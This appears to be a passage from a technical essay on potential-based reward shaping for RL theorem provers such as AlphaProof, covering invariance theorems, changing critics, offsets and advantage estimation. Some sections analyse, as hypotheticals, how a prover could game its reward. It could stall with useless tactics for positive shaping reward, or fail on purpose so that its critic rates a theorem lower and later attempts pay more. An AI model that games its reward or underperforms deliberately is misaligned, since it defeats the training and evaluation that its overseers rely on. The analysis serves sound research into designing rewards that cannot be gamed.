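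Each tactic earns a reward of −1, and the return is the undiscounted sum of these rewards until the attempt ends. A value of −5 therefore means that about five tactics remain. Only the search uses a discount factor, set to 0.99, when it converts the value V of trying a tactic into a score of 0.99^(−V−1). A tactic that finishes the goal at once has V = −1 and scores 1, while one that begins a 70-tactic proof scores about 0.5.

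When a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals, AlphaProof takes the minimum of their returns, so only the longest branch counts. If the subgoals need three and four tactics, the state after the split is worth −4 and the original goal −5, although the whole proof takes eight tactics. The search applies the same rule when it passes values up the tree, and it favours the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. Hubert and colleagues call adding the returns a "natural alternative", but they chose the minimum because it encourages the prover to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. For example, eight remaining tactics count as four if a split divides them evenly, but as seven if it divides them into one and seven.

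The value head first learns from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and then from the proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof finds. It does not train on failed attempts. It therefore estimates how long the proof will be if the prover finds one, and a low estimate does not mean that the goal is provable.

### From value to shaping reward

If Φ is the value and γ = 1, the shaped reward for a tactic is −1 + Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). A tactic that moves the value from −5 to −4 gets −1 − 4 + 5 = 0, and one that moves it from −5 to −7 gets −1 − 7 + 5 = −3.

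If the critic is exact and the proof has a single branch, the −3 means that the bad tactic made the proof three tactics longer. Before it, the prover could have finished in five tactics. Afterwards, it has used one and needs seven more, for a total of eight. As with any potential equal to V*, the shaped reward is 0 for a best tactic and negative for any other, by exactly the amount the tactic lowers the best achievable return. Without shaping, all eight tactics in the longer proof would get −1, and the rewards would not show which tactic was bad.

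AlphaProof's critic learns from the returns of proofs that AlphaProof found, which may not be the shortest. A tactic that opens the way to a shorter proof can therefore get a positive shaped reward. For example, if the tactic raises the critic's estimate from −5 to −2, the shaped reward is +2, which is the increase of 3 plus the tactic's own reward of −1.

*LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately a smaller network, with 1.3 billion parameters, can predict the number of tactics remaining. Its average error was 3.15 tactics when its input included the tactics so far, and 5.08 when it had only the proof state. A useful tactic changes the true count by only 1, so errors of this size could easily hide that change at a single step. The errors cancel over the whole attempt, but the prover has to learn from individual steps.

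George and colleagues also added these predictions to a best-first search, which raised the share of Mathlib theorems it proved from 41.4% to 45.2%. A search that used only the predictions and ignored the policy's tactic probabilities proved 18.5%. The researchers suggest using the predicted count as a reward in future work. The invariance theorem would apply only if the reward were the change in the prediction. For the more accurate version, the state would also have to include the tactics used so far.

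One possible reason for the 18.5% is that the predictor, like AlphaProof's value head, learned only from completed proofs. Lean's `exfalso` tactic replaces any goal with False, which is provable only if the hypotheses contradict each other. In completed proofs, a goal of False is always provable and may often be close to done, so a critic trained on them could give it a high value even when the hypotheses are consistent. If the value rose from −5 to −3, `exfalso` would earn a shaped reward of +1 even though it had made the goal unprovable.

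*QEDCartographer* (Sanchez-Stern, Varghese et al., 2024) uses `exfalso` to illustrate how a reward for simpler goals can go wrong. Its prover, for the proof assistant Coq, also estimates the number of remaining steps, but unlike AlphaProof, it trains the critic on some failures. When every tactic the policy proposes for a goal produces an error, the goal gets a value of 0, equivalent to infinitely many steps. Anyone using AlphaProof's critic as a potential would probably want to retrain it with examples like these, but with a finite floor on the value.

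### Charging for every tactic, valuing the hardest branch

A prover that works through one attempt at a time receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, on every branch. AlphaProof's value counts only the longest branch, so it differs from the prover's total reward once a proof splits. The table shows the shaped rewards for the eight-tactic proof above, first with the longest branch as Φ and then with the total over all branches. Both cases assume an exact critic and a prover that finishes the shorter branch before starting the longer one.

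| Tactics | Φ from longest branch | Φ from all branches |
|---|---|---|
| Split the goal | 0 | 0 |
| Three on the shorter branch | −1 each | 0 each |
| Four on the longer branch | 0 each | 0 each |
| Whole attempt | −3 | 0 |

Every tactic in this proof is necessary, but the longest-branch potential penalizes the three on the shorter branch. A useless tactic there would also get −1, so the shaping doesn't help the prover tell progress from stalling. If the prover starts with the longer branch instead, the penalties fall on different tactics, but the total is still −3.

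The mismatch can also favour the wrong plan. Suppose the same theorem has an unbranched proof of seven tactics. If every tactic costs 1, this proof is better than the split proof, which takes eight. But the critic's value for the theorem is −5, because the longest branch of the split proof has five tactics. Splitting the goal therefore earns 0, while the first tactic of the unbranched proof, which leaves six to go, earns −1 − 6 + 5 = −2. A prover that judged tactics by their immediate reward would choose the split. Over the whole attempt, the unbranched proof earns −2 and the split proof earns −3, so the shorter proof is still optimal, as the shaping theorem guarantees.

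Adding the step counts of the branches removes the problem. QEDCartographer does this by giving a goal that needs n steps a value of γⁿ and multiplying the values of the open goals. In one example, with γ = 0.9, an induction leaves a base case that needs one step (value 0.9) and a recursive case that needs five (value about 0.59). Their product is about 0.53, or 0.9⁶, which corresponds to six steps, whereas AlphaProof's rule would count five. LEVER also adds the costs of the subgoals in a split.

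Unlike adding probabilities in HyperTree Proof Search, adding tactic counts doesn't let a prover gain by opening trivial goals. If a prover with five tactics to go uses `have` to claim that 1 + 1 = 2, the count rises to six and the shaped reward is −2. Proving the claim then earns 0, because the −2 already covers both wasted tactics.

A designer could instead keep AlphaProof's objective and judge a proof by its longest branch. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell does not cover this case directly, because it assumes the return is a sum of rewards. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) points out that many important objectives cannot be written as such a sum, and discusses alternatives that include maximum and minimum objectives.

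The potentials can still cancel at γ = 1 if the designer computes the shaping separately along each branch and then takes the minimum. Suppose the critic scores a goal at −5, its subgoal A at −3 and its subgoal B at −4, but the prover uses six tactics on A and four on B. Counting the split, the longest branch takes seven tactics, so the shaped return should be −7 + 5 = −2. Branch A gets −1 − 3 + 5 = +1 for the split and −6 + 3 = −3 afterwards, totalling −2. Branch B gets 0 for both, so the minimum is −2, as required.

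If the designer instead gives one shaping reward for the split, based on the lower score of −4, that reward is 0. The prover then gets the minimum of −3 from A and 0 from B, so the total is −3. The size of this error depends on which branch the critic misjudged, so it can change which proof looks best. In this setting, the way shaping rewards are assigned at a split affects invariance as well as guidance.

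### Sign, scale and offset

At γ = 1, adding a constant to the potential of every unfinished state changes only the last shaping reward. When γ is below 1, it changes the shaping reward at every step. A tactic that leaves the potential unchanged gets F = γΦ − Φ, or −(1 − γ)Φ. This is a small reward when Φ is a negative tactic count (+0.05 at γ = 0.99 and Φ = −5) and a small penalty when Φ is a probability (−0.008 at γ = 0.99 and Φ = 0.8).

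With a penalty of 1 per tactic, a bonus of 0.05 hardly matters, but the bonus grows with the count. At Φ = −100 it cancels the penalty, and at Φ = −200 each useless tactic yields a net reward of +1. Bahrpeyma notes that single steps around a cycle can receive positive shaping rewards even though no cycle gives a net advantage relative to the original objective. From Φ = −200, the prover would receive 200 in discounted shaping reward on any route to an ending, and stalling only brings part of it forward. A prover early in training may still learn to stall because its estimates do not yet include the later rewards.

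The scale of the potential is part of the problem. At γ = 0.99, even an endless series of −1 rewards has a discounted return of only −100, so a potential of −200 is lower than any possible return. The discounted value of n remaining tactics is −(1 − 0.99ⁿ)/0.01, which is −4.90 for five tactics and −86.6 for 200. If the potential uses this value, a useless tactic at a distance of 200 has a net reward of −0.13, and a tactic that reduces the distance by one has a net reward of exactly 0.

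Dividing the converted value by 100 and adding 1 gives 0.99ⁿ, a positive score much like the one in AlphaProof's search. The two potentials rank proof states identically, but five tactics from a complete proof, a useless tactic gets a shaping reward of about +0.05 under the negative potential and −0.01 under the positive one.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that the kind of shaping error depends on the sign of the potential. A positive potential penalizes small improvements. At γ = 0.99, a rise from 0.8 to 0.805 gives a shaping reward of about −0.003. A negative potential rewards small setbacks, so a fall from −5 to −5.04 gives about +0.01. Adding a constant to the potential can't fix both errors. They matter little when a prover gains or loses whole tactics, but the mean of a 64-bin distribution can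 change by small fractions.

### The 2025 study of shifted potentials

Müller and Kudenko tested whether a constant offset could still make shaping more effective. They first had a Q-learner cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one, using V*, a perfect potential, for shaping. When all the Q-values started at 0, the learner found a good route quickly, though its behaviour took longer to settle. It failed to converge within 100,000 steps when the Q-values started at −1 or 1.

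Starting values are hard to set in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. They subtract b/(1 − γ) from Φ at every unfinished state, which adds b to every shaping reward except the last. They recommend b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the starting Q-value and r is the ordinary reward per step. A step that leaves the unshifted potential at 0 then doesn't change the starting estimate, while progress raises it and setbacks lower it.

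In the main gridworld experiments, γ was 0.95, attempts lasted at most 250 steps, and the potential was based on the distance to the goal. Müller and Kudenko tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1, with five training runs for each setting. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, the learner reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the constant shift in the potential matched the starting value. The potentials in the failed runs differed from those in the successful runs only by a constant, so they ranked the states in the same order.

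They then used a reward of −1 per step, as AlphaProof does. Again only one shift helped for each starting value, but some runs converged very quickly and others did not converge at all. With a starting value of 0, the recommended shift lowers the potential by 20. Because Φ must return to 0 when an attempt ends, the last step then gains an extra 20, even if the attempt has just run out of time. Some learners got stuck returning to a state where an earlier attempt had timed out.

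Müller and Kudenko also tested DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, on two standard control tasks with γ = 0.99 and ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, the learner balances a pole on a moving cart and receives a reward of 1 per step, so in theory b should be negative. Training with b at or below 0 beat training without shaping, while positive values left performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the reward is −1 per step. The potential was the car's speed. The learner solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and it did best with b = 1, the value recommended in theory. The problem with time-outs did not reappear.

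These are small tasks with fixed potentials, and the neural-network experiments used one algorithm with its default settings. The results are good evidence that an offset can determine whether training succeeds within a given budget, but they don't show how large the effect would be in a prover. An accurate tactic count may also need no offset at γ = 1, because it already cancels the penalty for every useful tactic, as b = 1 does for an ordinary step in Mountain Car.

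### Attempts that end without a proof

A solved proof state has no tactics remaining, so its value is 0, as a terminal potential should be. But a time-out can end the attempt in a state whose value is far from 0. Suppose that γ = 1 and a prover with a limit of 30 tactics goes from a state with a value of −5 to one with a value of −50. It loses 45 in shaping reward, but when time runs out and Φ returns to 0, the last tactic earns +50. The total is correct, and the optimal policy is unchanged. However, a prover whose input doesn't include the time remaining could learn to associate the hopeless state with a large reward, much as some learners did in the gridworld.

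Each tactic has a reward of −1, so a state with k tactics left cannot be worth less than −k. The designer can therefore fix the problem by setting Φ to the higher of the critic's value and −k. The theorem still applies, and the potential rises to 0 as the tactics run out. With 20 tactics left, the hopeless state has a potential of −20 instead of −50. The next useless tactic gets −1 − 19 + 20 = 0, as does each one after it, and there is no large reward at the end.

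After this correction, every attempt that times out has the same total return, whether it came within one tactic of a proof or made no progress. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) treats this as a drawback of zero terminal potentials, because the returns then give the learner no lasting incentive to explore nearer the goal. It keeps nonzero potentials at the end, giving up the guarantee so that shaping has a stronger effect on learning speed. This looks like a poor trade for a prover whose critic may overrate dead ends.

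Whether AlphaProof's reward encourages finding a proof also depends on how attempts end. An attempt stops only when the prover finds a proof or exhausts its budget, and the search discards invalid tactics. If an invalid tactic ended the attempt, as in Ousherovitch and Tewari's model, a prover five tactics from a proof would get a higher return by failing immediately (−1) than by finishing the proof (−5). Shaping would preserve this preference, with a return of +4 for failing and 0 for proving the theorem. A designer should therefore let the attempt continue after an invalid tactic but still penalize that tactic. A bonus for success is also needed, because otherwise a proof completed with the last permitted tactic is worth no more than a time-out.

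### Training on a single theorem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the theorem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, including simplifications, generalisations and possible lemmas. A copy of the general network then learns from attempts to prove or disprove these variants and the theorem. Each of the three Olympiad proofs took two to three days of this test-time training. On a benchmark of past Olympiad problems, a 12-hour search on one of Google's TPU chips solved 43.7%, while test-time training with 500 TPU-days per problem solved 58.3%.

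The critic's score for any one theorem probably changes fastest during test-time training. The main training phase spreads 1 million training steps over about 80 million formal statements, so most updates have little to do with any particular theorem. Test-time training allows 2.5 million steps, and the new problems are all variants of the target, or of a few targets when several share a run. The replay buffer is also a third of the size, so newly found proofs can displace old ones sooner. A quarter of the training data still comes from Mathlib and the main phase, which should help preserve the network's general skills. In the main phase, a tenth of the data comes from Mathlib.

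The value head gets no training data from the target until AlphaProof proves it, so the target's score can change only through what the network learns from the variants. If the network learns a useful technique from one variant, its estimate of the target proof's length could fall sharply from one critic version to the next. If an update raised a state's score from −40 to −25 between the prover's arrival and departure, the part of the shaping reward that no longer cancels would be as large as the penalty for 15 tactics.

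## Devlin and Kudenko's theorem: potentials that change while the agent acts

Those 15 tactics' worth of reward do not cancel because the code uses one score when the prover arrives at a state and another when it leaves. Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012) showed that the rewards still cancel however the potential changes, provided that each visit to a state uses a single score. Several systems were already changing their potentials during training, although every existing proof assumed a fixed one. In a 2004 thesis, Laud even claimed that the potential had to converge before the learner could.

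### The theorem and its proof

Let Φ_t(s) be the score of state s at time t, and suppose that the prover reaches state s_t at time t. The shaping reward for its next tactic is

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t).

The critic scores each state once, on arrival. The program adds γ times that score to the reward for the tactic that led to the state, and subtracts the same stored score from the reward for the tactic applied to that state.

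Over an attempt of T tactics, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

−Φ₀(s₀) + [γΦ₁(s₁) − γΦ₁(s₁)] + [γ²Φ₂(s₂) − γ²Φ₂(s₂)] + … + γ^T Φ_T(s_T).

Every bracket subtracts a number from itself, so it makes no difference whether Φ₂ resembles Φ₁ or why the critic changed. If the final potential is 0, the total is −Φ₀(s₀), and shaping shifts the return of every attempt from the same start by the same amount. Devlin and Kudenko then average over everything that could follow action a in state s at time t, which gives

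Q*_shaped(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ_t(s).

As with a fixed potential, the best action stays the best.

In the short proof of "q and p", an update raised the second state's score from 0.5 to 0.6. The shaping reward for leaving that state now uses the stored score of 0.5 too, so the shaping rewards again sum to −0.2. The rule also prevents a prover from gaining net shaping reward within an attempt by influencing its critic. If a tactic triggers an update that raises the next state's score from 0.4 to 0.9, the prover receives an extra 0.5 on arrival and loses it with the following tactic.

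The published proof sums rewards over an infinite sequence, and Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that it omits episodic tasks. Bahrpeyma restates the theorem with the same conditions on endings and discounting that a fixed potential needs, with one exception. In an endless task, a single bound on the potential must now hold at all times as well as in all states. A critic that outputs a probability meets this condition because its output always lies between 0 and 1.

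Bahrpeyma also requires the score to be available when the prover chooses its next tactic. If the program computed a state's score only after that choice, the score could depend on the tactic chosen, and subtracting it would no longer affect all tactics equally.

Wiewiora's equivalence holds between a fixed potential and a table of initial values, but Devlin and Kudenko prove that no initial table can reproduce a changing potential. When a shaped learner takes an action into a state whose potential has changed since training began, its estimate for that action moves by an extra αγ times the change, where α is the learning rate. Its estimates for the other actions available in the state it left do not move. With α = 0.05 and γ = 1, a rise in potential from 0.2 to 0.8 creates a difference of 0.03, which could reverse the ranking of two similar actions.

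Devlin and Kudenko argue that for a single learner such reversals are temporary and affect only its exploration. They also see an advantage in a changing potential, which can guide exploration with knowledge gained after training began.

### Random potentials in a maze and a coordination game

Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem with potentials that never converged. A Q-learner had to cross a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. The reward was −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal, γ was 1, and an episode stopped after 1,000 steps. Some learners had no shaping. Others received a new random potential between 0 and 50 for every state they entered. A third group received random potentials between 0 and the current distance to the goal, which on average rewarded moving away from it.

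In 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, the learners found the 41-step route with or without shaping. This disproved the view that a learner can't converge until its potential does.

The shaped learners took longer, however, as we should expect from these potentials. The difference between two random numbers from 0 to 50 has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 20, so the first kind of shaping added noise much larger than the penalty of 1 per step. The second kind subtracted an average of 0.5 from the reward for a step towards the goal and added an average of 0.5 for a step away. Devlin and Kudenko call the uniform random potential the worst possible case for this maze, and refer readers to earlier systems for examples of faster learning. Their maze experiment therefore shows that a useless potential need not prevent convergence, but it does not show whether a changing potential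 that carries real information speeds up learning.

It also tests only one kind of change, because both random potentials vary around a fixed average in each state. A learner can average this noise away over many visits. A critic's scores can instead drift during training. Its score for a goal might climb from 0.2 to 0.8 over a run, and an average over past visits would then lag behind the current score.

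The experiment provides little evidence about endings either. Devlin and Kudenko don't mention setting the potential to zero at the goal, but their uniform random potential averages 25 wherever an episode stops, so the final term could not favour one ending over another.

In their other experiment, shaping did improve the outcome. Two learners played a game in which the first could choose a safe reward of 5 or a gamble. The gamble gave a reward of 10 if both then picked the same action and −10 if they did not. Without shaping, the pair learned to coordinate on the reward of 10 less than 10% of the time. With either of two kinds of random potential, they did so more often and never settled on the outcome with a reward of −10.

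With several learners, the theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no learner can gain by changing only its own policy. Here the random rewards changed how the pair explored, which changed the equilibrium they reached. A prover that works alone has no partner to coordinate with, so we can infer little about theorem proving from this gain.

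Later work suggests that preserving the optimal policies can even slow learning. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three methods for stopping exploration bonuses from changing the optimal policies in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards. None outperformed the uncorrected bonus.

### Steps of an attempt and versions of the critic

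Devlin and Kudenko use one index for time, but a prover's steps and the revisions to its potential can happen at different rates. Bahrpeyma counts steps with t and revisions with k. The two counts advance together only if the critic changes after every tactic. In a large system, training may run alongside many proof attempts, so new weights can arrive during one attempt and between two others.

If the designer holds critic version k fixed for a whole attempt, the potential is a fixed function during that attempt, so the 1999 theorem applies. The shaping rewards sum to −Φ_k(s₀). The next attempt may use version k + 1, which changes the sum to −Φ_{k+1}(s₀), but within each attempt the sum is the same whichever route the prover takes. The 2012 theorem is needed only when the critic can change during an attempt.

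### The error from always using the newest critic

A natural way to write the shaping code is to score both ends of each step with whatever version of the critic is current. If Φ_t is the version in use at step t, the shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ_t(s_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t).

Now state s_t contributes γ^tΦ_{t−1}(s_t) on arrival and −γ^tΦ_t(s_t) on departure. With a potential of 0 at the end, the total is

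−Φ₀(s₀) + Σ γ^t (Φ_{t−1}(s_t) − Φ_t(s_t)),

where the sum runs over the states between the first and the last. A score that falls during a visit leaves a bonus, and a score that rises leaves a penalty. The sum depends on which states the attempt passed through, so it can change which policy looks best.

Suppose that γ = 1 and the prover can begin a proof either by induction (route A), which succeeds with probability 0.4, or by contradiction (route B), which succeeds with probability 0.6. The critic scores the first state of route A at 0.8 and that of route B at 0.6. While the prover is in the state it chose, an update lowers A's score to 0.3 and leaves B's unchanged. The table omits the critic's score for the theorem itself, which is the same for both routes.

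| | Route A, newest critic | Route B, newest critic | Route A, stored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added on arrival | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Subtracted on departure | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Average task reward | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Route A gains 0.5 from the update and looks better than route B, although it succeeds less often. The update improved the critic's estimate, since 0.3 is much closer than 0.8 to A's true chance of success. As a critic learns, it generally lowers the scores of states it overrated and raises those of states it underrated. This error therefore rewards the prover for visiting overrated states and penalizes it for visiting underrated ones.

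A single update can't sustain that incentive, because A's score stays at 0.3 afterward and the next visit brings no bonus. But the bonus could recur if failures on route A lowered the score during visits and training on other proofs raised it again between visits.

Small changes can also accumulate. If every score falls by 0.01 from one tactic to the next, the prover receives a total bonus of 0.3 for an attempt of 31 tactics, which passes through 30 intermediate states. It receives only 0.1 for an attempt of 11 tactics, so it is rewarded for taking longer.

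A bonus that depends on the route doesn't always do harm. If the update had lowered A's score by only 0.1, route B would still have been ahead, 0.6 to 0.5. Forbes and colleagues prove that some shaping rewards preserve the optimal policies even though their totals depend on the learner's actions. But those rewards need careful design, whereas the errors here depend on whatever the critic happens to learn during the attempt.

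### Storing the score or freezing the critic

The designer can fix the error by storing the score each state had when the prover reached it, as the 2012 theorem requires, or by freezing the critic until the attempt ends. Both methods give the correct total, but they can assign very different rewards to individual tactics.

Suppose the AlphaProof-style critic is used again, with γ = 1 and a task reward of −1 per tactic, and an update raises its score for the current state from −40 to −25. The prover then applies a tactic that brings it one tactic closer to a proof, reaching a state that the new critic scores at −24 and the old one would have scored at −39.

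| Scoring rule | Reward for the tactic | Error in the attempt's total |
|---|---|---|
| Newest critic at both ends | −1 − 24 + 25 = 0 | −15 |
| Stored arrival score | −1 − 24 + 40 = +15 | 0 |
| Critic frozen for the attempt | −1 − 39 + 40 = 0 | 0 |

Using the newest critic gives a sensible reward for this tactic but the wrong total, so the mistake is hard to notice. Storing the score corrects the total but gives the tactic +15 only because it came just after the update. A learner that sees this reward may become more likely to repeat the tactic. Freezing the critic avoids both problems.

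Lidayan and colleagues likewise recommend updating a learned potential only between batches of experience. They argue that shaping preserves optimality as long as the potential stays fixed within each episode.

Freezing the critic leaves long attempts with an outdated version, and a server that scores states for many attempts at once has to keep several versions in memory. Storing scores adds almost no overhead, since the program keeps one number for each running attempt and calls the critic once per state instead of twice. Freezing looks better when attempts are short compared with the time between updates. When they are long, storing scores is more practical, and smaller updates would reduce the jumps.

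### When the critic depends on the prover

A prover's critic learns from the prover's own attempts, so its scores depend on what the prover has done. Bahrpeyma argues that when a potential depends on the weights of a value function, the contents of a replay buffer or the current policy, the usual conclusion of invariance in the original decision process "does not follow and should not be claimed".

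Other researchers do claim it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites the 2012 theorem for a potential that it retrains on images from the learner's own experience. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, prove a version for potentials that may depend on the entire training history. Their condition is that the expected value of

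γ^{N−t}Φ_N − Φ_t

must not depend on the action at step t, where N is the step at which the episode ends. A final potential of 0 and a score stored on arrival satisfy this condition, whatever the critic has learned from.

The two positions concern different claims. The telescoping sum supports a claim about the order of returns. The sum holds on every attempt, even when the prover's own tactics caused the updates. Suppose that the theorem's score is 0.5 when an attempt begins. A policy with a 0.6 chance of success then has an average shaped return of 0.1, and one with a 0.4 chance has −0.1. Updates during the attempt change neither average, so the better policy's average remains 0.2 higher.

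Bahrpeyma objects to a stronger claim, that the shaped problem is still a stationary Markov decision process over proof states. In such a process, the rewards for a given tactic in a given proof state follow the same rule throughout training, but a changing critic changes that rule. The shaped value of a tactic is Q*(s, a) − Φ_t(s), which changes whenever the critic does.

This can mislead a learner that keeps one estimate for each tactic. Suppose two tactics in the same state have true values of 0.6 and 0.4. The learner last tried the better one when the state's score was 0.5, and estimated its shaped value at 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. It last tried the worse one earlier, when the score was 0.2, and estimated 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. It now prefers the worse tactic, although the better one would lead by 0.2 under any single version of the critic. Trying both again under the current critic would correct the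 order, but the critic's next update could disturb it again.

The order of policies by return thus doesn't depend on the learner, which may still fail to discover it. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning assumes a fixed decision process, so it doesn't establish that a learner will converge while its potential is changing. Forbes and colleagues similarly note that exploration bonuses often change over time, so a value function with no time index can't be expected to converge.

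Bahrpeyma's warning about what a learner can rely on is therefore correct, but it doesn't refute the 2012 identity. A designer who uses a learned critic as a potential can claim that shaping preserves the order of policies within each attempt, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy.

In principle, adding the missing information to the state would make the process stationary again. For AlphaProof, the state would have to include every weight of the critic and the replay buffer used for the next update. Such a state would almost never recur, so the prover could learn little from repeated visits. Bahrpeyma adds that invariance over this enlarged process would not imply invariance over the original one.

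The problem is easier if the potential depends only on time, because the state then needs just one more number. A designer could save versions of the critic during one training run and use them on a fixed timetable in a second run with a new prover, which would then have no influence on the potential. The designer could also stop updating the critic for the last part of training. The potential is fixed for experience collected after that point, so the 1999 theorem applies to it directly.

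### Potentials over the learner's whole history

The claim about the order of returns also applies only to policies compared within one attempt. Over many attempts at the same theorem, the prover receives −Φ(s₀) each time, from successive versions of a critic trained partly on the prover's own behaviour. If the prover failed on purpose until the theorem's score dropped from 0.6 to 0.1, it would receive 0.5 more on each later attempt for as long as the score stayed there. A learner that optimised its reward over the whole training run would therefore have an incentive to fail on purpose. Methods such as PPO don't create this incentive, because they optimise the return of each attempt and ignore its effect on later critics.

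Lidayan and colleagues analyse this longer horizon. They treat the entire training run as one decision process, in which the state includes the full history of states, actions and rewards. A learning algorithm is then itself a policy, because it chooses the next action on the basis of that history. They call the model a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, since the learner starts with beliefs about what task it faces and revises them from experience. A potential φ can depend on the whole history h, and the shaping reward is

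F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1}).

This formula applies to every step of training, including the step from the end of one attempt to the start of the next. The prover therefore receives the new starting score before that score is subtracted, so it gains nothing by making its critic pessimistic.

A critic's scores depend on its training history, so they qualify as such a potential. Lidayan and colleagues prove that shaping of this form never changes which learning algorithm is optimal, and that no other form guarantees this for every BAMDP. The theorem concerns the best way to learn over a whole lifetime and doesn't guarantee that a particular prover will end training with the best proving policy. Even an optimal learner may reasonably stop exploring before finding that policy.

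The result applies most directly to meta-learning, in which an outer program trains a learning algorithm. Lidayan and colleagues tested it on two-armed slot machines in which one arm paid out 10% of the time and the other 90%. The inner learner had ten pulls to find and use the better arm. When the potential was the number of times the learner had pulled whichever arm paid out first, the outer program found good learning strategies sooner and still reached the optimal one. When the outer program received that number directly as a reward, it produced a learner that stuck with the first arm to pay out, even if that was the worse arm.

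### What bounded, increasing potentials guarantee

For an ordinary learner, which optimises one attempt at a time, Lidayan and colleagues prove a weaker result. They do not set the potential to 0 when an attempt ends, because what the learner has found out remains useful afterwards. Over an attempt of N steps that begins at training step t, the shaping rewards sum to

γ^N φ(h_{t+N}) − φ(h_t).

The first term depends on what the learner does, so it can favour the wrong policy. But suppose φ has an upper bound and never falls during training. Then for any small ε > 0, there is a point in training after which φ never rises by as much as ε again. If, after that point, the learner reaches a policy that maximises the shaped return, that policy's task return is within ε of the best possible.

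The theorem doesn't specify when that point comes. If φ runs from 0 to 1, at most 20 successive attempts can each raise it by 0.05 or more, but the last of them could come very late.

The proof also assumes that all attempts have the same length, but a prover's attempts rarely do. For attempts that end early, Lidayan and colleagues add the shaping rewards that the remaining steps would have produced if the history had stayed unchanged. With γ = 1 these rewards are all 0, so attempts that end early need no correction.

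They tested the idea with PPO on the Mountain Car task, in ten training runs for each kind of reward. A reward for the car's distance from the bottom of the valley taught the car to avoid the goal and keep collecting that reward. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential avoided this problem but did not help either, possibly because the car lost shaping reward every time it rolled back. A smoothed record of the greatest distance so far in training, which never falls, worked best, and the car learned to reach the goal sooner.

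A prover's critic doesn't meet the condition, since its score falls whenever the prover makes a mistake or an update corrects an overestimate. A running maximum of the critic's scores would meet it, but a single dead end with a score of 0.99 would leave almost no room for later increases.

A better candidate is the critic's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of goals with known outcomes. Lidayan and colleagues build a similar potential from the accuracy of a model that predicts the environment, and add it to a potential that stays fixed within each episode. A designer could likewise add the critic's best accuracy to the potential from a frozen critic. The frozen critic would guide the prover within a proof, and the accuracy term would reward attempts that improved the learning critic. Until accuracy levelled off, however, the prover could gain by exploring informative goals instead of finishing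 its proof.

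## Advantage estimation: when training already uses the critic as a potential

When a prover learns by PPO, the algorithm already uses changes in the critic's score to determine which tactics to make more likely, even without a shaping reward. Rewarding the prover for those changes as well may therefore use the same information twice.

### Weighting each tactic by its advantage

PPO is a policy-gradient method. After the prover makes a batch of attempts, PPO adjusts the probability of each tactic the prover chose according to a weight. A positive weight makes the tactic more likely in that state, and a negative weight makes it less likely. The simplest weight is the total reward that followed the tactic. If a proof earns 1 and anything else earns 0, every tactic in a successful attempt gets the same weight, however little it contributed, and the prover learns nothing from a failed attempt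 because every weight is zero.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward helps training respond more to unexpected outcomes. In a state where the prover succeeds 90% of the time, a success should change the prover little and a failure should change it a lot. Any baseline that does not depend on the chosen tactic leaves the average update unchanged, because the tactics' probabilities must sum to 1, so subtracting the same amount from every tactic's reward has no net effect.

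The usual baseline is V(s), the average future reward from state s under the prover's current policy. If Q(s, a) is the average future reward after tactic a, the difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of that tactic. The prover has to estimate both quantities. It can look one step ahead and use the critic's error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), or it can wait for the attempt to end and use the actual rewards. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combined the two. Their estimate for the tactic at step t is

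δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the first error counts.

### The critic's error as a shaped reward

Schulman and colleagues noticed that δ is the reward a learner would receive under potential-based shaping with Φ = V. Generalized advantage estimation sums these shaped rewards with the steeper discount γλ. They also showed that shaping lowers the true Q and V at a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so every tactic's true advantage stays the same.

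At λ = 1, the critic's scores for later states cancel when the errors are summed, and the estimate becomes the discounted return minus V(s_t). This requires that one version of the critic score the whole attempt and that its value be 0 where the attempt ends. V(s_t) is then only a baseline, so a wrong critic can make the estimates noisier but adds no bias to the gradient.

When λ is below 1, the later scores no longer cancel completely. The next state's score is added with weight γ on arrival and subtracted with weight γλ on departure, which leaves γ(1 − λ)V(s_{t+1}), plus smaller shares of the scores after that. If the critic is exact, the remaining terms are correct on average. Otherwise, its errors bias the gradient. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise because it persists even with unlimited data, and training may settle on a policy that is not even locally optimal.

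The task reward is the same for every λ, so the best policy is also the same. A biased gradient affects whether training finds that policy, and the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell does not cover whether it will.

If the goal is to maximise the undiscounted reward, setting the discount γ below 1 biases the gradient even when the critic is exact. Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ in their experiments was much lower than the best γ, probably because λ introduces far less bias than γ when the critic is reasonably accurate.

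### An overrated state in a three-tactic attempt

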